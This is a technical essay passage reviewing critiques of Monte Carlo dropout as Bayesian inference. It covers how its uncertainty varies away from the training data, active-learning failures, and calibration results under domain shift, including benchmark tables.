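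MC dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets and was beaten on RMSE only on the yacht dataset. This was a strong result for a method that needed no new software, but it is weak evidence that the spread across masks approximates a posterior. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 units, with dropout rates of 0.05 or 0.005. At the lower rate, about 78% of passes drop none of the hidden units. Gal and Ghahramani also tuned the noise precision τ on held-out data, so much of the reported uncertainty was the same for every input.

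They reran the Boston experiment without dropout, which removes the spread. The log-likelihood fell from −2.46 to −2.59, still almost level with probabilistic backpropagation. Dropout helped, but most of the score came from accurate predictions and a well-chosen constant. The benchmark also split each dataset at random, so the test examples resembled the training examples and the experiment did not test performance under shift.

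### Point masses in the wrong places

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the family q itself. Suppose training sets a model's two weights to 3 and 2. Ignoring the usual rescaling, dropout allows only four models: (3, 2), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). At d = 0.5, each has probability 0.25. Even if the data show beyond doubt that the first weight is between 2.9 and 3.1, half of the masks will still set it to zero.

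With P weights that can each be dropped, there are 2^P such points, each a copy of the learned weights with some replaced by zero. The learned weights therefore determine the positions of all the points, and the approximation has many separate peaks even when the true posterior has one. Gal and Ghahramani had described their distribution as highly multimodal, which seems useful for approximating a complicated posterior, but Le Folgoc and colleagues call the peaks an artefact of the design.

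They demonstrate this on a regression problem where the exact posterior is known. The true function is a sum of ten evenly spaced bumps whose heights are drawn from a standard normal distribution. The model has the same ten bumps, so it can represent the true function exactly, and its observations have a known noise level of 0.25. Dropout produces 2^10 = 1,024 possible models, none of which is the true one, so MC dropout gives the true function a probability of zero, and the divergence of its approximation from the exact posterior is infinite. A Gaussian approximation that treats the ten weights as independent has a divergence of 3.2, and allowing correlations between them reduces it to 0.8.

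The infinite divergence is the less serious problem. A deep ensemble would fail the same test, because any finite collection of models will almost certainly miss the true values of ten continuous parameters. Such a collection can still predict well if its points are spread roughly like the posterior. The location of the points is more serious, because it depends on the size of the learned weights and on d, and neither measures how precisely the data determine a weight.

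Le Folgoc and colleagues offer another reading, in which dropout changes the model instead of approximating the original one. In their model, each weight has an on-off switch with a prior probability d of being off. Proper inference would use the data to update that prior. MC dropout finds a single best value for each weight but still draws the switches from the prior.

### A divergence that does not exist

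The derivation also has a gap. KL(q‖p) is defined only if q gives zero probability to every set that has zero probability under p. A Gaussian prior spreads its probability over a continuum, so any single point has zero probability, but dropout's q puts all its probability on single points. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) conclude in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that the divergence is undefined, and so is the objective that dropout is supposed to minimise. Ghahramani also co-wrote the original argument.

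Gal and Ghahramani had already met a form of this problem in the appendix to the original paper, where they replace each point with a very narrow Gaussian of width σ and note that the divergence "blows-up" as σ approaches zero. They avoid this by setting σ to machine epsilon, a measure of the relative rounding error of a computer's arithmetic, and treating log σ as a constant. With σ = 10⁻³³, for example, log σ is about −76, which adds roughly 76 to the divergence for every weight, or 76 million for a network with a million weights. With σ = 10⁻¹⁶, the total added would be about 37 million. The precision of the arithmetic therefore changes the value of the objective but not the best weights, because the added constant is the same whatever the weights are.

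Hron and colleagues make this repair rigorous by subtracting a constant that grows to infinity as σ shrinks and proving that the remainder approaches a limit, which they call the quasi-KL divergence. A second repair, from Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, restricts the weights to a fine grid of values and leads to the same limit. Dropout training therefore minimises a well-defined objective, and existing code does not need to change.

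The repaired objective loses one useful property. The standard variational objective gives a bound on log p(Y | X), which people can use to compare priors, but the quasi-KL version does not. Hron and colleagues suggest that this may be why users have to tune the length-scale and similar settings on validation data. They also leave open whether minimising the new objective yields a sensible approximation to the posterior. One simple case is encouraging: when the task is to approximate a two-dimensional Gaussian with a distribution confined to a line, the best line runs along the direction of greatest variance. (The other half of their paper shows that a popular prior for Gaussian dropout, which multiplies units by continuous noise, generally yields no valid posterior. That criticism does not apply to MC dropout with random zeros.)

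### The same loss fits other models

Even a flawless derivation would not show that the Bayesian interpretation of dropout is the only valid one, because different models can share a training loss. Melis, Blundell and colleagues (2018), in *Pushing the bounds of dropout*, construct an infinite family of models for which the dropout loss is a valid bound. One member averages the probabilities from different masks, as MC dropout does. Another takes their geometric mean, and a third switches dropout off and makes a single pass. All have the same learned weights, so the loss cannot determine which way of predicting is correct.

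They argue that dropout is best seen as training the model used in the single pass, since the bound is exact for that model. In one test, they trained a language model with dropout and then reduced the dropout rate in steps at evaluation. The cross-entropy on the training text, where lower is better, fell steadily from 2.878 at the full rate to 2.731 with dropout off. They conclude that "dropout trains a deterministic model first and foremost". The test measures only fit to the training data, so it doesn't show that the spread is useless as a warning. But it does undermine the inference that, because the loss matches a variational objective, the masks are samples from a posterior. *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) supports a similar conclusion by deriving the dropout loss as a bound on the objective for a single best set of weights.

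Others prefer to see MC dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) quotes an argument for this view from the 2017 paper that proposed deep ensembles. The argument is that a posterior must depend on the training data, so the ensemble view is more plausible when nobody has tuned the dropout rate on those data. The learned weights still depend on the data, so the argument is about the amount of randomness around them.

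### Learning the dropout rate

The best reply to this objection is to learn the dropout rate d from the data. Gal, Hron and Kendall do this in *Concrete Dropout* (2017), using smooth masks that allow gradient descent to adjust d. They start from what they call a degeneracy of the fixed-rate version, where a network can reduce the spread only by shrinking its weights, which eventually makes its predictions worse.

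Learning d requires a part of the divergence that ordinary dropout can ignore. For a layer with K inputs, the divergence is, up to a constant,

(1 − d) (l²/2) ‖M‖² − K H(d), where H(d) = −d log d − (1 − d) log(1 − d)

H(d), the entropy of one on-off switch, is largest at d = 0.5, so it pulls the dropout rate towards 0.5, most strongly in wide layers. The training loss divides the divergence by the number of training examples, N, so this pull weakens as the dataset grows, and the data-fit term pushes the rate towards zero. A fixed rate has no such mechanism for reducing uncertainty as data accumulate.

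The learned rates moved in the predicted direction. On noisy points from a straight line, they were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The performance gains were modest. On nine regression datasets, learned rates had an average rank of 2.44 by log-likelihood, against 2.56 for ordinary MC dropout and 1.44 for a deep Gaussian process. Log-likelihood improved from −1.48 to −0.84 on the dataset for the energy efficiency of buildings but fell from −2.82 to −3.12 on the one for concrete strength. In a network that labels road scenes, learned rates improved calibration and raised the score for overlap with the correct regions from 67.2 to 67.4. All these networks are old, but the comparison with tuned rates still shows that learning the rate mostly saves the work of searching for it.

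*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) accepts that MC dropout with a learned rate implicitly performs variational inference. Learning the rate answers the complaint that the data do not affect the amount of randomness. However, it changes the probabilities of the point masses that worried Le Folgoc and colleagues but leaves their locations unchanged. The KL divergence also still needs a workaround, for which *Concrete Dropout* uses the grid of values from Gal's thesis.

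Many users still choose a fixed dropout rate by accuracy, as in *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties*, although a rate that suits accuracy won't necessarily give the right amount of uncertainty. The choice can matter a great deal. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) found a rate of 0.1 best for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, even 0.1 performed badly and the experimenters used 0.05.

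Learned dropout rates may also have a drawback under shift. On MNIST, the rates in the first two layers fell to zero once the training set was large enough. Dropout then no longer varies the early features, so the model has the same weakness as one with only last-layer dropout.

### What a true posterior would do under shift

If MC dropout sampled from the posterior, its samples should disagree about inputs where the training data impose few constraints, which would help with domain shift and perhaps with unseen classes. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested this on small regression problems in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. A Gaussian process and a network with weights sampled from its posterior both became less certain where there were no training data, while MC dropout's uncertainty stayed roughly constant. They caution that more experiments are needed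 before rejecting the method, but the result contradicts the claimed equivalence on the kind of problem where it is easiest to check.

Even an exact posterior would not guarantee good predictions. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, studied networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is very slow but approximates the exact posterior much more closely than dropout does. On clean CIFAR-10 images, averaging these networks' predictions beat an ordinarily trained network's accuracy by more than five percentage points. But on heavily pixelated versions, the averaged predictions were 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

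They explain this using the corners of MNIST images, which are always black. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weights attached to it don't affect any training prediction, and their posterior is the same as their prior. If a test image has grey corners, each sampled network multiplies the grey values by random weights and passes the resulting noise to the next layer. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks those weights to zero, so the corners don't affect the network's output.

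MC dropout should behave like the ordinary network here, because weight decay shrinks the same learned weights to zero and dropout masks leave them at zero. This protects its accuracy from grey corners, but it also means that grey corners won't make its predictions vary across masks. The exact posterior might therefore be better at detecting this shift, despite being the worse classifier. The accuracy figures do not settle that, but they show why "more Bayesian" and "more robust" are separate claims.

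The theory does not cover changes in class frequencies. In the earlier example, a shadow means a 20% chance of pneumonia at one hospital and 91% at another. With enough scans from the first hospital, every plausible network would output 20%, so even a perfect posterior would wrongly give 20% at the second, with little uncertainty. A posterior over networks with three labels also excludes any network with a fourth, so for a new disease the sampled networks may give different labels or all give the same wrong one.

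Without the Bayesian interpretation, MC dropout still tests how much a prediction depends on particular units and averages over related networks. This can be useful, since a hospital can check on labelled scans how well the uncertainty score picks out misdiagnoses without deciding what the dropout masks represent. But the masks only produce variations on a single trained network. Gillis and Trappenberg write that they therefore tend to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data, whereas the separately trained members of a deep ensemble can reach quite different solutions. A successful check at one hospital also gives no assurance about a new one, because the theory that might have connected the two does not hold for dropout as people normally use it.

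## How the spread across masks varies with distance from the training data

For MC dropout to warn about unfamiliar inputs, its passes should disagree more where training data are missing. Whether they do can be calculated exactly for very small networks, and experiments show how far the results carry over to larger ones. Most of this work concerns regression, where the spread is the variance or standard deviation of the outputs across masks, excluding the constant noise term 1/τ.

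### One linear unit

Consider a single unit that multiplies its input x by a weight w, when the true relation is y = bx. Its output is zwx, where z is 0 with probability d and 1 otherwise. Without weight decay, training looks for the w with the smallest average squared error over masks. At input x this error is

E[(zwx − bx)²] = x² [(1 − d)(w − b)² + d b²]

The last term does not depend on w, so the best weight is w = b, whatever the inputs are and however many there are. The output is then bx when the unit is present and 0 when it is absent, which gives

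variance = d(1 − d) b² x²

(The usual rescaling changes the learned weight but leaves these outputs the same.)

With b = 1 and d = 0.5, the standard deviation is |x|/2, so it is 1 at x = 2, 5 at x = 10 and 0 at x = 0. If every training example has x = 2 or x = −2, the passes agree exactly at x = 0, even though there is no training data there.

The zero spread at the origin is not in itself a mistake. For a line through the origin with known noise variance σ² and a flat prior on the slope, the exact posterior variance of the prediction is x²σ²/Σx_n², where the sum runs over the training inputs. This variance is also zero at the origin, because every candidate line passes through it, and it also grows with x².

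The main problem is the size of the spread. With N examples at x = 2 and x = −2 and σ = 1, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 5/√N at x = 10, which is 0.5 for 100 examples and 0.05 for 10,000. MC dropout gives 5 in both cases, which is the correct value for N = 1. If the true slope is zero, MC dropout gives no spread, no matter how few examples support that slope.

For any network, the squared error averaged over masks equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance across masks. Training on squared error therefore penalizes spread at the training inputs but not at any others. The spread at a new input is a by-product of fitting the training data.

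### Many units

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, extend the calculation to K units whose weights add up to a constant prediction. If the training targets have an average of m, the variance after training is

K d(1 − d) m² / (K(1 − d) + d)²

With K = 1 this is the earlier formula with m in place of bx. For large K it is close to d m² / ((1 − d)K), so doubling the number of units halves the variance. The variance depends on the dropout rate, the width of the network and the size of the target, but not on the number of examples or the noise in them.

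Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula with 500 units and 3,200 targets that averaged 10. At d = 0.2 the formula gives a variance of 0.050. The measured variance was 0.058 when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 when it was 10. At d = 0.5 the formula gives 0.199, and the measurements were 0.214 and 0.249. The exact posterior variance of an average would be a hundred times larger with the noisier data. They attribute the small discrepancies to sampling, but they used a million passes, which should leave very little sampling error. More likely, noisy targets left the 500 weights less equal, which raises the variance.

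Their tests on a small non-linear network gave similar results. When the targets were noise around a constant and the last layer had a bias, training set the network's weights to zero and stored the constant in the bias, so the spread vanished. Without that bias, the spread was the same at every input and larger at the higher dropout rate. On noiseless curves, again without the bias, the spread varied with the height of the curve, so the estimated uncertainty was lowest wherever the network's output was near zero.

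The spread's dependence on the output can easily look like a response to missing data, because an extrapolated curve often rises or falls steeply. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest limiting dropout to the inner layers when outputs vary widely, since non-linear layers after the last dropout layer can weaken this dependence. Last-layer dropout leaves no non-linear layers to do so.

### Does the spread shrink with more data?

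Copying every training example a thousand times does not change the spread across masks. Dropout training minimises an average over the examples, and copying them all equally leaves that average, and therefore the best weights, unchanged. Ian Osband criticised MC dropout on this point in a 2016 workshop paper, using a linear calculation that Verdoja and Kyrki later corrected. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives a more general proof.

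Osband and colleagues concede that the result is "somewhat contrived", since real datasets grow by adding new examples rather than copies. But a Bayesian who treats each example as an independent observation would be much more certain after a thousand copies. The difference matters in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and may use its uncertainty to decide what to try next. If the uncertainty does not fall, the program can keep exploring options it has already tried many times.

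The proof assumes that the weight decay and dropout rate stay fixed, but defenders of MC dropout can reply that both should change with the dataset size, N. The variational formula in the appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* makes weight decay proportional to 1/N.

For the linear unit, changing only the weight decay makes matters slightly worse. With weight decay set by that formula, the best weight is

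w = bS / (S + l²/(Nτ))

where S is the average of x² over the training set, and l and τ are the length-scale and noise precision as before. With l = τ = 1 and data at x = 2 and x = −2, w is 0.89b for two examples and 0.998b for 100. Weight decay holds the weight down when data are scarce and releases it as they accumulate, so the standard deviation rises by about 12%.

Adjusting the dropout rate is a more promising remedy. The linear unit matches the exact posterior when d(1 − d)b² = σ²/(NS). With b = σ = 1 and S = 4, this means a rate of about 0.0025 for 100 examples and 0.000025 for 10,000. The right rate also depends on the slope, so a single rate cannot suit units with very different slopes.

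Learning the dropout rate, as *Concrete Dropout* does, allows the spread to shrink with more data in principle. In its test on noisy points from a straight line, the spread fell as the training set grew from 10 examples to 10,000, and the network's estimate of the noise approached the true value. The learned rates never fell below about 0.2, whereas the linear unit would need a reduction closer to a thousandfold. But the network had 1,024 units in each hidden layer, and a wide network can also reduce its spread by dividing the output among more units. The test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the result shows that the spread can shrink with more data but not that it is larger where data are missing. Osband and colleagues add that there is no guarantee of how quickly the method approaches exact inference.

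One alternative to Monte Carlo dropout trains several networks and adds the output of a different fixed, random network to each. Training fits each sum to the data, so the sums agree on the training data. Elsewhere, the random networks can make the sums differ, providing a source of uncertainty that dropout masks lack.

### A gap between two clusters

If a drug trial includes only patients aged 20 to 30 and 60 to 70, an estimate of the drug's effect should be less certain for a 45-year-old than for patients in those age groups. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt et al., 2019) proves that MC dropout can't represent this greater uncertainty between the groups in a ReLU network with one hidden layer if dropout isn't applied to the inputs.

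Such a network computes

f(x) = c + Σ z_i w_i max(0, a_i(x)), where a_i(x) = u_i · x + v_i

Here u_i and v_i are the weights and bias that lead into hidden unit i, w_i is its output weight and z_i is its on-off switch. Only the switches are random, and they are independent of one another, so their variances add up:

Var f(x) = d(1 − d) Σ w_i² max(0, a_i(x))²

Along any straight line through input space, a_i changes at a constant rate. Each unit's squared term is therefore constant, or zero up to some point and a rising parabola after it, or the mirror image of that. These shapes are all convex, meaning that a chord between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex, so the variance is convex. Its value at any point between two inputs is therefore at most the larger of its values at those inputs.

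If the standard deviation of the drug's predicted effect is 2 units at ages 25 and 65, it is therefore at most 2 at age 45. This bound holds for every setting of the weights, so a better optimiser or a different weight decay cannot remove it. The proof assumes that the switches are independent. If the masks dropped units in correlated groups, the variance would contain extra terms that could be negative, and it might then rise in the gap between 25 and 65.

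Convexity allows the spread to grow outside the data but does not require this in every direction. A unit that is active only for x > 0 contributes no spread for x < 0. If a network made of such units were trained on inputs between 1 and 2, its estimated uncertainty would fall as x moved below 1, away from the training data.

Foong and colleagues tested whether MC dropout's convex variance comes from the network model, as it does in exact inference for a straight line, or from the dropout approximation. They used a network with 50 hidden units and a dropout rate of 0.05, and trained it on two clusters of points in a plane, centred near (1, 1) and (−1, −1). They compared MC dropout with two references, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Gaussian process that the network approaches as it gets wider. The references agreed closely and were markedly less certain between the clusters than at them.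 MC dropout was as confident in the middle as at the data, and since the references were not, this confidence comes from the approximation rather than the model.

Dropping inputs as well makes the variance non-convex, but with one hidden layer, the variance at the origin still cannot exceed the largest variance among any set of points that surrounds it. People usually centre their data, so the origin tends to lie in the middle of the training set.

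Input dropout can also keep the spread large at points that are well represented in the training data, whatever the network's depth. If a network has a single input, a mask removes it with probability d, and the output is then the same for every x. If the standard deviation is below ε at two values of x, their mean predictions can differ by at most 2ε√(2/d). With d = 0.1, predictions that differ by 10 require a standard deviation of at least 1.1 at one of the two values, even if the training set contains a million examples of each. This limit weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows, unless the two points differ in only one input.

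### What a second hidden layer can do

A second hidden layer removes the restriction in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that for any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function on a bounded region, some ReLU network with two hidden layers can approximate both arbitrarily closely. The result holds for any dropout rate between 0 and 1, provided that dropout isn't applied to the inputs.

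The construction uses two units in the second hidden layer that compute the same value, a(x). One has an output weight of 1 and the other of −1. When a mask keeps both units or drops both, they contribute nothing. When it drops only one, they contribute a(x) or −a(x). The pair therefore has no effect on the mean and adds a variance of

2d(1 − d) a(x)²

The first hidden layer can give a(x) almost any shape, including one that is near zero at the training data and large in a gap in that data. Other units produce the mean prediction. The network contains many copies of these units with small weights, so the effects of their masks largely cancel.

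Training does not find MC dropout networks whose standard deviation is right both at the data and in the gaps between clusters. Foong and colleagues trained networks with up to ten hidden layers on two clusters of data and measured the standard deviation at 300 points along the line joining the clusters. Between the clusters, MC dropout's standard deviation was often about a tenth of a Gaussian process's, while at the clusters it was somewhat too large. Extra layers did not help. A prior with smaller weights made the network less overconfident in the gap but more underconfident at the data.

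The researchers then tested whether the optimiser was failing to find a good solution. They trained a network with two hidden layers to match the mean and variance of the Gaussian process directly, which gave it the right uncertainty in the gap in the training data. They then switched to the ordinary dropout loss in steps of 10% and trained for another 100,000 iterations. The extra uncertainty in the gap disappeared, and they concluded that the loss is at least partly responsible for dropout's failure to show it.

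The cancelling pair suggests why. It does not improve the mean prediction, it adds error wherever a(x) is nonzero at a training input, and weight decay penalises its weights. At a fixed dropout rate, no term in the loss favours keeping it. The variational objective does contain a term that favours randomness, but that term depends only on the dropout rate, so even with a learned rate, no term directly favours placing the spread in the gap.

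### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning tests these estimates in practice. A model starts with a few labelled examples, and at each step a person labels the example the model is most uncertain about. If the uncertainty is informative, the model should learn faster than it would from randomly chosen examples.

Foong and colleagues tried this on the Naval dataset, which has 11,934 examples, each with 14 inputs, from ship propulsion systems. They began with five random examples, added 50 more one at a time, and retrained the network from scratch after each addition. The table gives the final root mean squared error, averaged over 20 runs. A model that always predicts the average would score about 1.

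| Method | 1 hidden layer | 2 hidden layers | 3 hidden layers | 4 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen examples | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random examples | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| MC dropout, chosen examples | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| MC dropout, random examples | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

(For the Gaussian process, the number of layers refers to the network whose infinitely wide version it represents.)

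Choosing examples by MC dropout's uncertainty roughly tripled the error with one hidden layer, reduced it by about a tenth with three, and made no clear difference with two or four. Choosing them by the Gaussian process's uncertainty cut the Gaussian process's error by a factor of three or more at every depth, so the choice of examples mattered.

Convexity explains only part of this failure. With one hidden layer, the procedure missed many clusters but sometimes chose examples from clusters near the middle of the data. The larger problem, consistent with Osband's criticism, was that MC dropout's uncertainty stayed high in clusters that already had many labels, so the procedure kept choosing examples from them. This happened even though Foong and colleagues had set the weight decay by the variational formula. They kept the dropout rate at 0.05 throughout.

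The size of the effect may not be typical. The Naval dataset was chosen because active learning had already failed on it. Most of the variation in its inputs also lies along one direction, so many of its examples fall roughly between others.

### Beyond the edge of the data

The best-known evidence that MC dropout's spread grows with distance comes from the 2016 conference version of *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on the earlier part of a record of about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa, Hawaii, and had them extrapolate to the later part. The networks had four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units and dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.2. Some used ReLU units, and others used TanH units, whose output always lies between −1 and 1.

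None of the networks continued the seasonal cycle. At a point far beyond the training data, an ordinary single pass through the five-layer ReLU network predicted zero, the average of the centred data, and gave no indication of uncertainty. MC dropout on the same network also predicted poorly, but its spread had grown, as had that of a Gaussian process. With TanH units, the spread stayed bounded and was so small that Gal and Ghahramani plotted a band of eight standard deviations instead of the usual two.

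"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" attributes the difference between TanH and ReLU networks to their corresponding to different Gaussian processes. A more direct explanation is that the output of a TanH network cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values of its final weights plus a bias, so the spread across masks is bounded at any distance from the data. A ReLU network with a fixed mask eventually becomes linear in any direction (the same property makes softmax outputs overconfident far from the data). Different masks usually give different slopes, so the spread grows in proportion to distance.

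The growth therefore depends on the type of unit as well as on the absence of data, so it can be misleading. The linear unit's spread is five times as large at x = 10 as at x = 2, even if every training example has x = 10.

Later work found much less growth. Djupskås and colleagues, whose 2025 paper appeared in conference proceedings in January 2026, generated data from the function

f(x) = sin(4x) + r₀ + r₁x + (r₂ + ½)x²

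with r₀, r₁ and r₂ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The training inputs lay between −1.3 and 1.3, except for a gap from −0.5 to 0.5. There were 15, 50 or 150 of them, with noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.2. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, a dropout rate of 0.15 and weight decay of 0.0001. The comparison methods were a Gaussian process and a TanH network with weights sampled from its posterior.

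The comparison methods became clearly less certain where data were missing, but MC dropout did not. Its intervals were nearly constant in width, and in some places they were narrower in the gap than at the data. More noise widened them by a similar amount at every input, which does not help locate the gap. In Verdoja and Kyrki's linear network, by contrast, noise had little effect.

A test with two inputs gave the same result. The training points surrounded a hole, where the target function had ripples found nowhere else. The Gaussian process, trained on 500 points, had a larger variance inside the hole than outside. The dropout network, with wider layers and 10,000 training points, had about the same variance inside and outside, even though its errors in the hole were large.

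Djupskås and colleagues also repeated the one-input experiment with different random seeds, which change the network's starting weights. The mean predictions differed between seeds, but the interval width stayed flat across inputs for each seed. When they pooled the passes from several networks, the combined spread grew in the gap and beyond the data, because separately trained networks differ most where no data constrain them. The pooled spread resembled that of the Bayesian methods even more closely when they trained the networks without dropout. Most of the useful signal therefore came from the different starting weights, as in a deep ensemble, and pooling has the same drawback of having to train several networks.

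These results are less contradictory than they seem. In a ReLU network, the lines for different masks may separate slowly near the data and still be far apart a long way from it. The Mauna Loa networks were also much larger and deeper. Extrapolating to later years does not test the spread in gaps in the training data, where Foong and colleagues and Djupskås and colleagues agree.

The newer experiments also have limits. Djupskås and colleagues tuned their settings once and used them for every dataset size, although the variational argument requires the weight decay, and preferably the dropout rate, to change with dataset size. The Gaussian process had a smooth covariance function that suited the smooth one-input target, and the comparison of widths relies mainly on plots. The conclusion about MC dropout's estimates is more cautious in the published abstract, which has "may not be as reliable"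 where the preprint had "is not".

Different settings might not have helped much, however. The engineering tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) found that MC dropout's uncertainty changed considerably with the dropout rate, the length of training and the size of the network, but the method was consistently poor at detecting inputs unlike the training data.

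These results are harder to apply to medical scans, which have many thousands of pixels. Few new images lie between training images in the strict sense of Foong and colleagues' theorem, so its rule against extra uncertainty in a gap may seldom apply directly. The dependence on scale is more relevant. In a ReLU network without biases, halving the brightness of every pixel halves every score in every pass, and therefore the standard deviation across masks. A scanner that produces darker images would then reduce this standard deviation even if the network had never seen such images, and a brighter scanner would increase it. Biases weaken the effect. Rescaling each image to a standard brightness removes it, but also removes any warning that the brightness had changed.

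## Domain shift: known classes, changed inputs

A change of scanner can lower the spread across masks, so a small spread on scans from a new machine is weak evidence that the network's predictions on them are accurate. Tests on labelled data from changed conditions better show how well MC dropout works. It does best at keeping probabilities calibrated, where it usually beats a plain network (one trained without dropout and run once). It is less reliable at ranking predictions by their risk of error, and in a large test on eye scans it was worse than guessing at flagging images from a new country.

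### When masks agree and when they don't

Suppose a network must choose between pneumonia and healthy, and 20 units feed its final layer. Call the pneumonia score minus the healthy score the lead. With d = 0.1 and the usual rescaling, four scans might look like this:

| Scan | Contributions of the 20 units | Lead | Standard deviation across masks | Masks in which pneumonia loses its lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
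| Pneumonia, clear image | 0.5 each | 10 | 0.75 | Almost none |
| Pneumonia, blurred, evidence fades | 0.05 each | 1 | 0.075 | Almost none |
| Pneumonia, blurred, evidence conflicts | Eleven of 0.5, nine of −0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 16% |
| Healthy, with a misleading texture | 0.5 each | 10 | 0.75 | Almost none |

A single pass without dropout gives both blurred scans a 0.73 probability of pneumonia. When blur weakens the evidence evenly, the spread across dropout masks shrinks along with pneumonia's lead, and the predictions still agree. When the evidence conflicts, dropping a few units can change the prediction, but averaging over the masks only lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.71. Dropout in earlier layers can have a larger effect.

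The danger is a confident error on a healthy scan. Perhaps the sickest patients in the training data were scanned on a machine that leaves a faint texture, and the new hospital uses a similar machine for everyone. If all 20 units respond to the texture, nearly every dropout mask gives the same wrong answer for a healthy scan, with high confidence. Dropout training encourages several units to carry the same information, so an answer tends to survive the loss of a few units even when it is wrong.

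Separately trained networks have a better chance of disagreeing about such a scan. Malinin, Band and colleagues argue in *Shifts*, a 2021 collection of datasets with real domain shifts, that the members of an ensemble pick up different spurious correlations, which partly cancel when their predictions are averaged. Dropout masks share one set of trained weights, so averaging their predictions should cancel much less. This explanation is inferred from how the methods work, as the experiments that compare them measure the outputs and do not trace the cause of each mistake.

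### Corrupted photographs

In the best-known comparison, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) trained a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. They tested both on 80 distorted versions of each test set, made by applying 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. MC dropout averaged predictions over 128 forward passes, and the deep ensemble had ten networks.

The table gives the results across the shifted versions. The Brier scores are sums over all labels, so the worst possible score is 2.

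| Dataset | Method | ECE, median | ECE, 75th percentile | Brier score, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 |
| CIFAR-10 | Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.416 |
| CIFAR-10 | MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 |
| ImageNet | Plain network | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
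| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| ImageNet | Last-layer dropout | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.723 |
| ImageNet | MC dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| ImageNet | Deep ensemble | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |

On CIFAR-10, MC dropout's median ECE was almost three quarters lower than the plain network's and level with the ensemble's. MC dropout did much worse on the harder distortions, with an ECE of 0.174 compared with the ensemble's 0.110. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortions grew stronger, and good calibration on clean images did not reliably predict good calibration on distorted ones.

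Temperature scaling needs only one forward pass, yet on the harder CIFAR-10 distortions its ECE was almost as low as MC dropout's. This is surprising because it applies the same constant however distorted the image is, while a network's overconfidence tends to grow with the distortion. Dropout had a consistently better Brier score than temperature scaling on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, although Ovadia and colleagues write that dropout consistently performed better.

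They also write that last-layer dropout did worse than the plain network on shifted images, but their figures are more favorable to it. On CIFAR-10, it had a slightly worse ECE and a slightly better Brier score. On ImageNet, it improved both and roughly matched temperature scaling. It was still far less well calibrated than dropout throughout the network, as one would expect if distortion damages the early features.

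### Better calibrated but worse overall

On ImageNet, MC dropout had a much better median ECE than the plain network, 0.043 against 0.102, but a worse median Brier score, 0.754 against 0.733. The rankings can differ because the Brier score also depends on the network's accuracy and on how well it separates easy images from hard ones.

Suppose network A is 100% confident and 95% accurate on half of the images, and 75% confident and 65% accurate on the other half. Its ECE is 0.075. Network B is 75% confident and 75% accurate on every image, so its ECE is zero. If we count only the squared error in the stated confidence, A's Brier score is 0.144 and B's is 0.188. B scores worse despite being perfectly calibrated because its confidence is the same for every answer, whether or not that answer is likely to be right.

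Calibration also has a limited effect on the Brier score, because the score squares the gap between confidence and accuracy. A gap of 0.10 in the confidence for one label adds only 0.01. Removing most of the plain network's overconfidence on ImageNet could therefore improve the score only slightly, and a modest loss of accuracy or discrimination would outweigh that gain.

The dropout rate may explain that loss. Ovadia and colleagues tuned the settings of their other networks on held-out data, but not those of their ImageNet networks. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* found that even a dropout rate of 0.1 can be too high on ImageNet. A user who looks only at ECE could easily miss the loss.

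Performance on handwritten digits was a poor guide to the results above. On rotated and shifted MNIST images, a form of variational inference that gives each weight its own Gaussian distribution was clearly the best method, even though it had the lowest accuracy on clean digits. It was hard to get working on larger problems, and the deep ensemble beat it on CIFAR-10.

### Advertising data

MC dropout's best result in the 2019 benchmark came from the Criteo dataset, which contains no images. The task is to predict whether a user clicks on an online advertisement, using 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. About a quarter of the 37 million examples are clicks. To simulate shift, Ovadia and colleagues replaced each categorical value with a random one at a chosen probability, which crudely imitates how categories appear and disappear over time.

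| Method | ECE, median | ECE, 75th percentile | Brier score, median | Brier score, 75th percentile |
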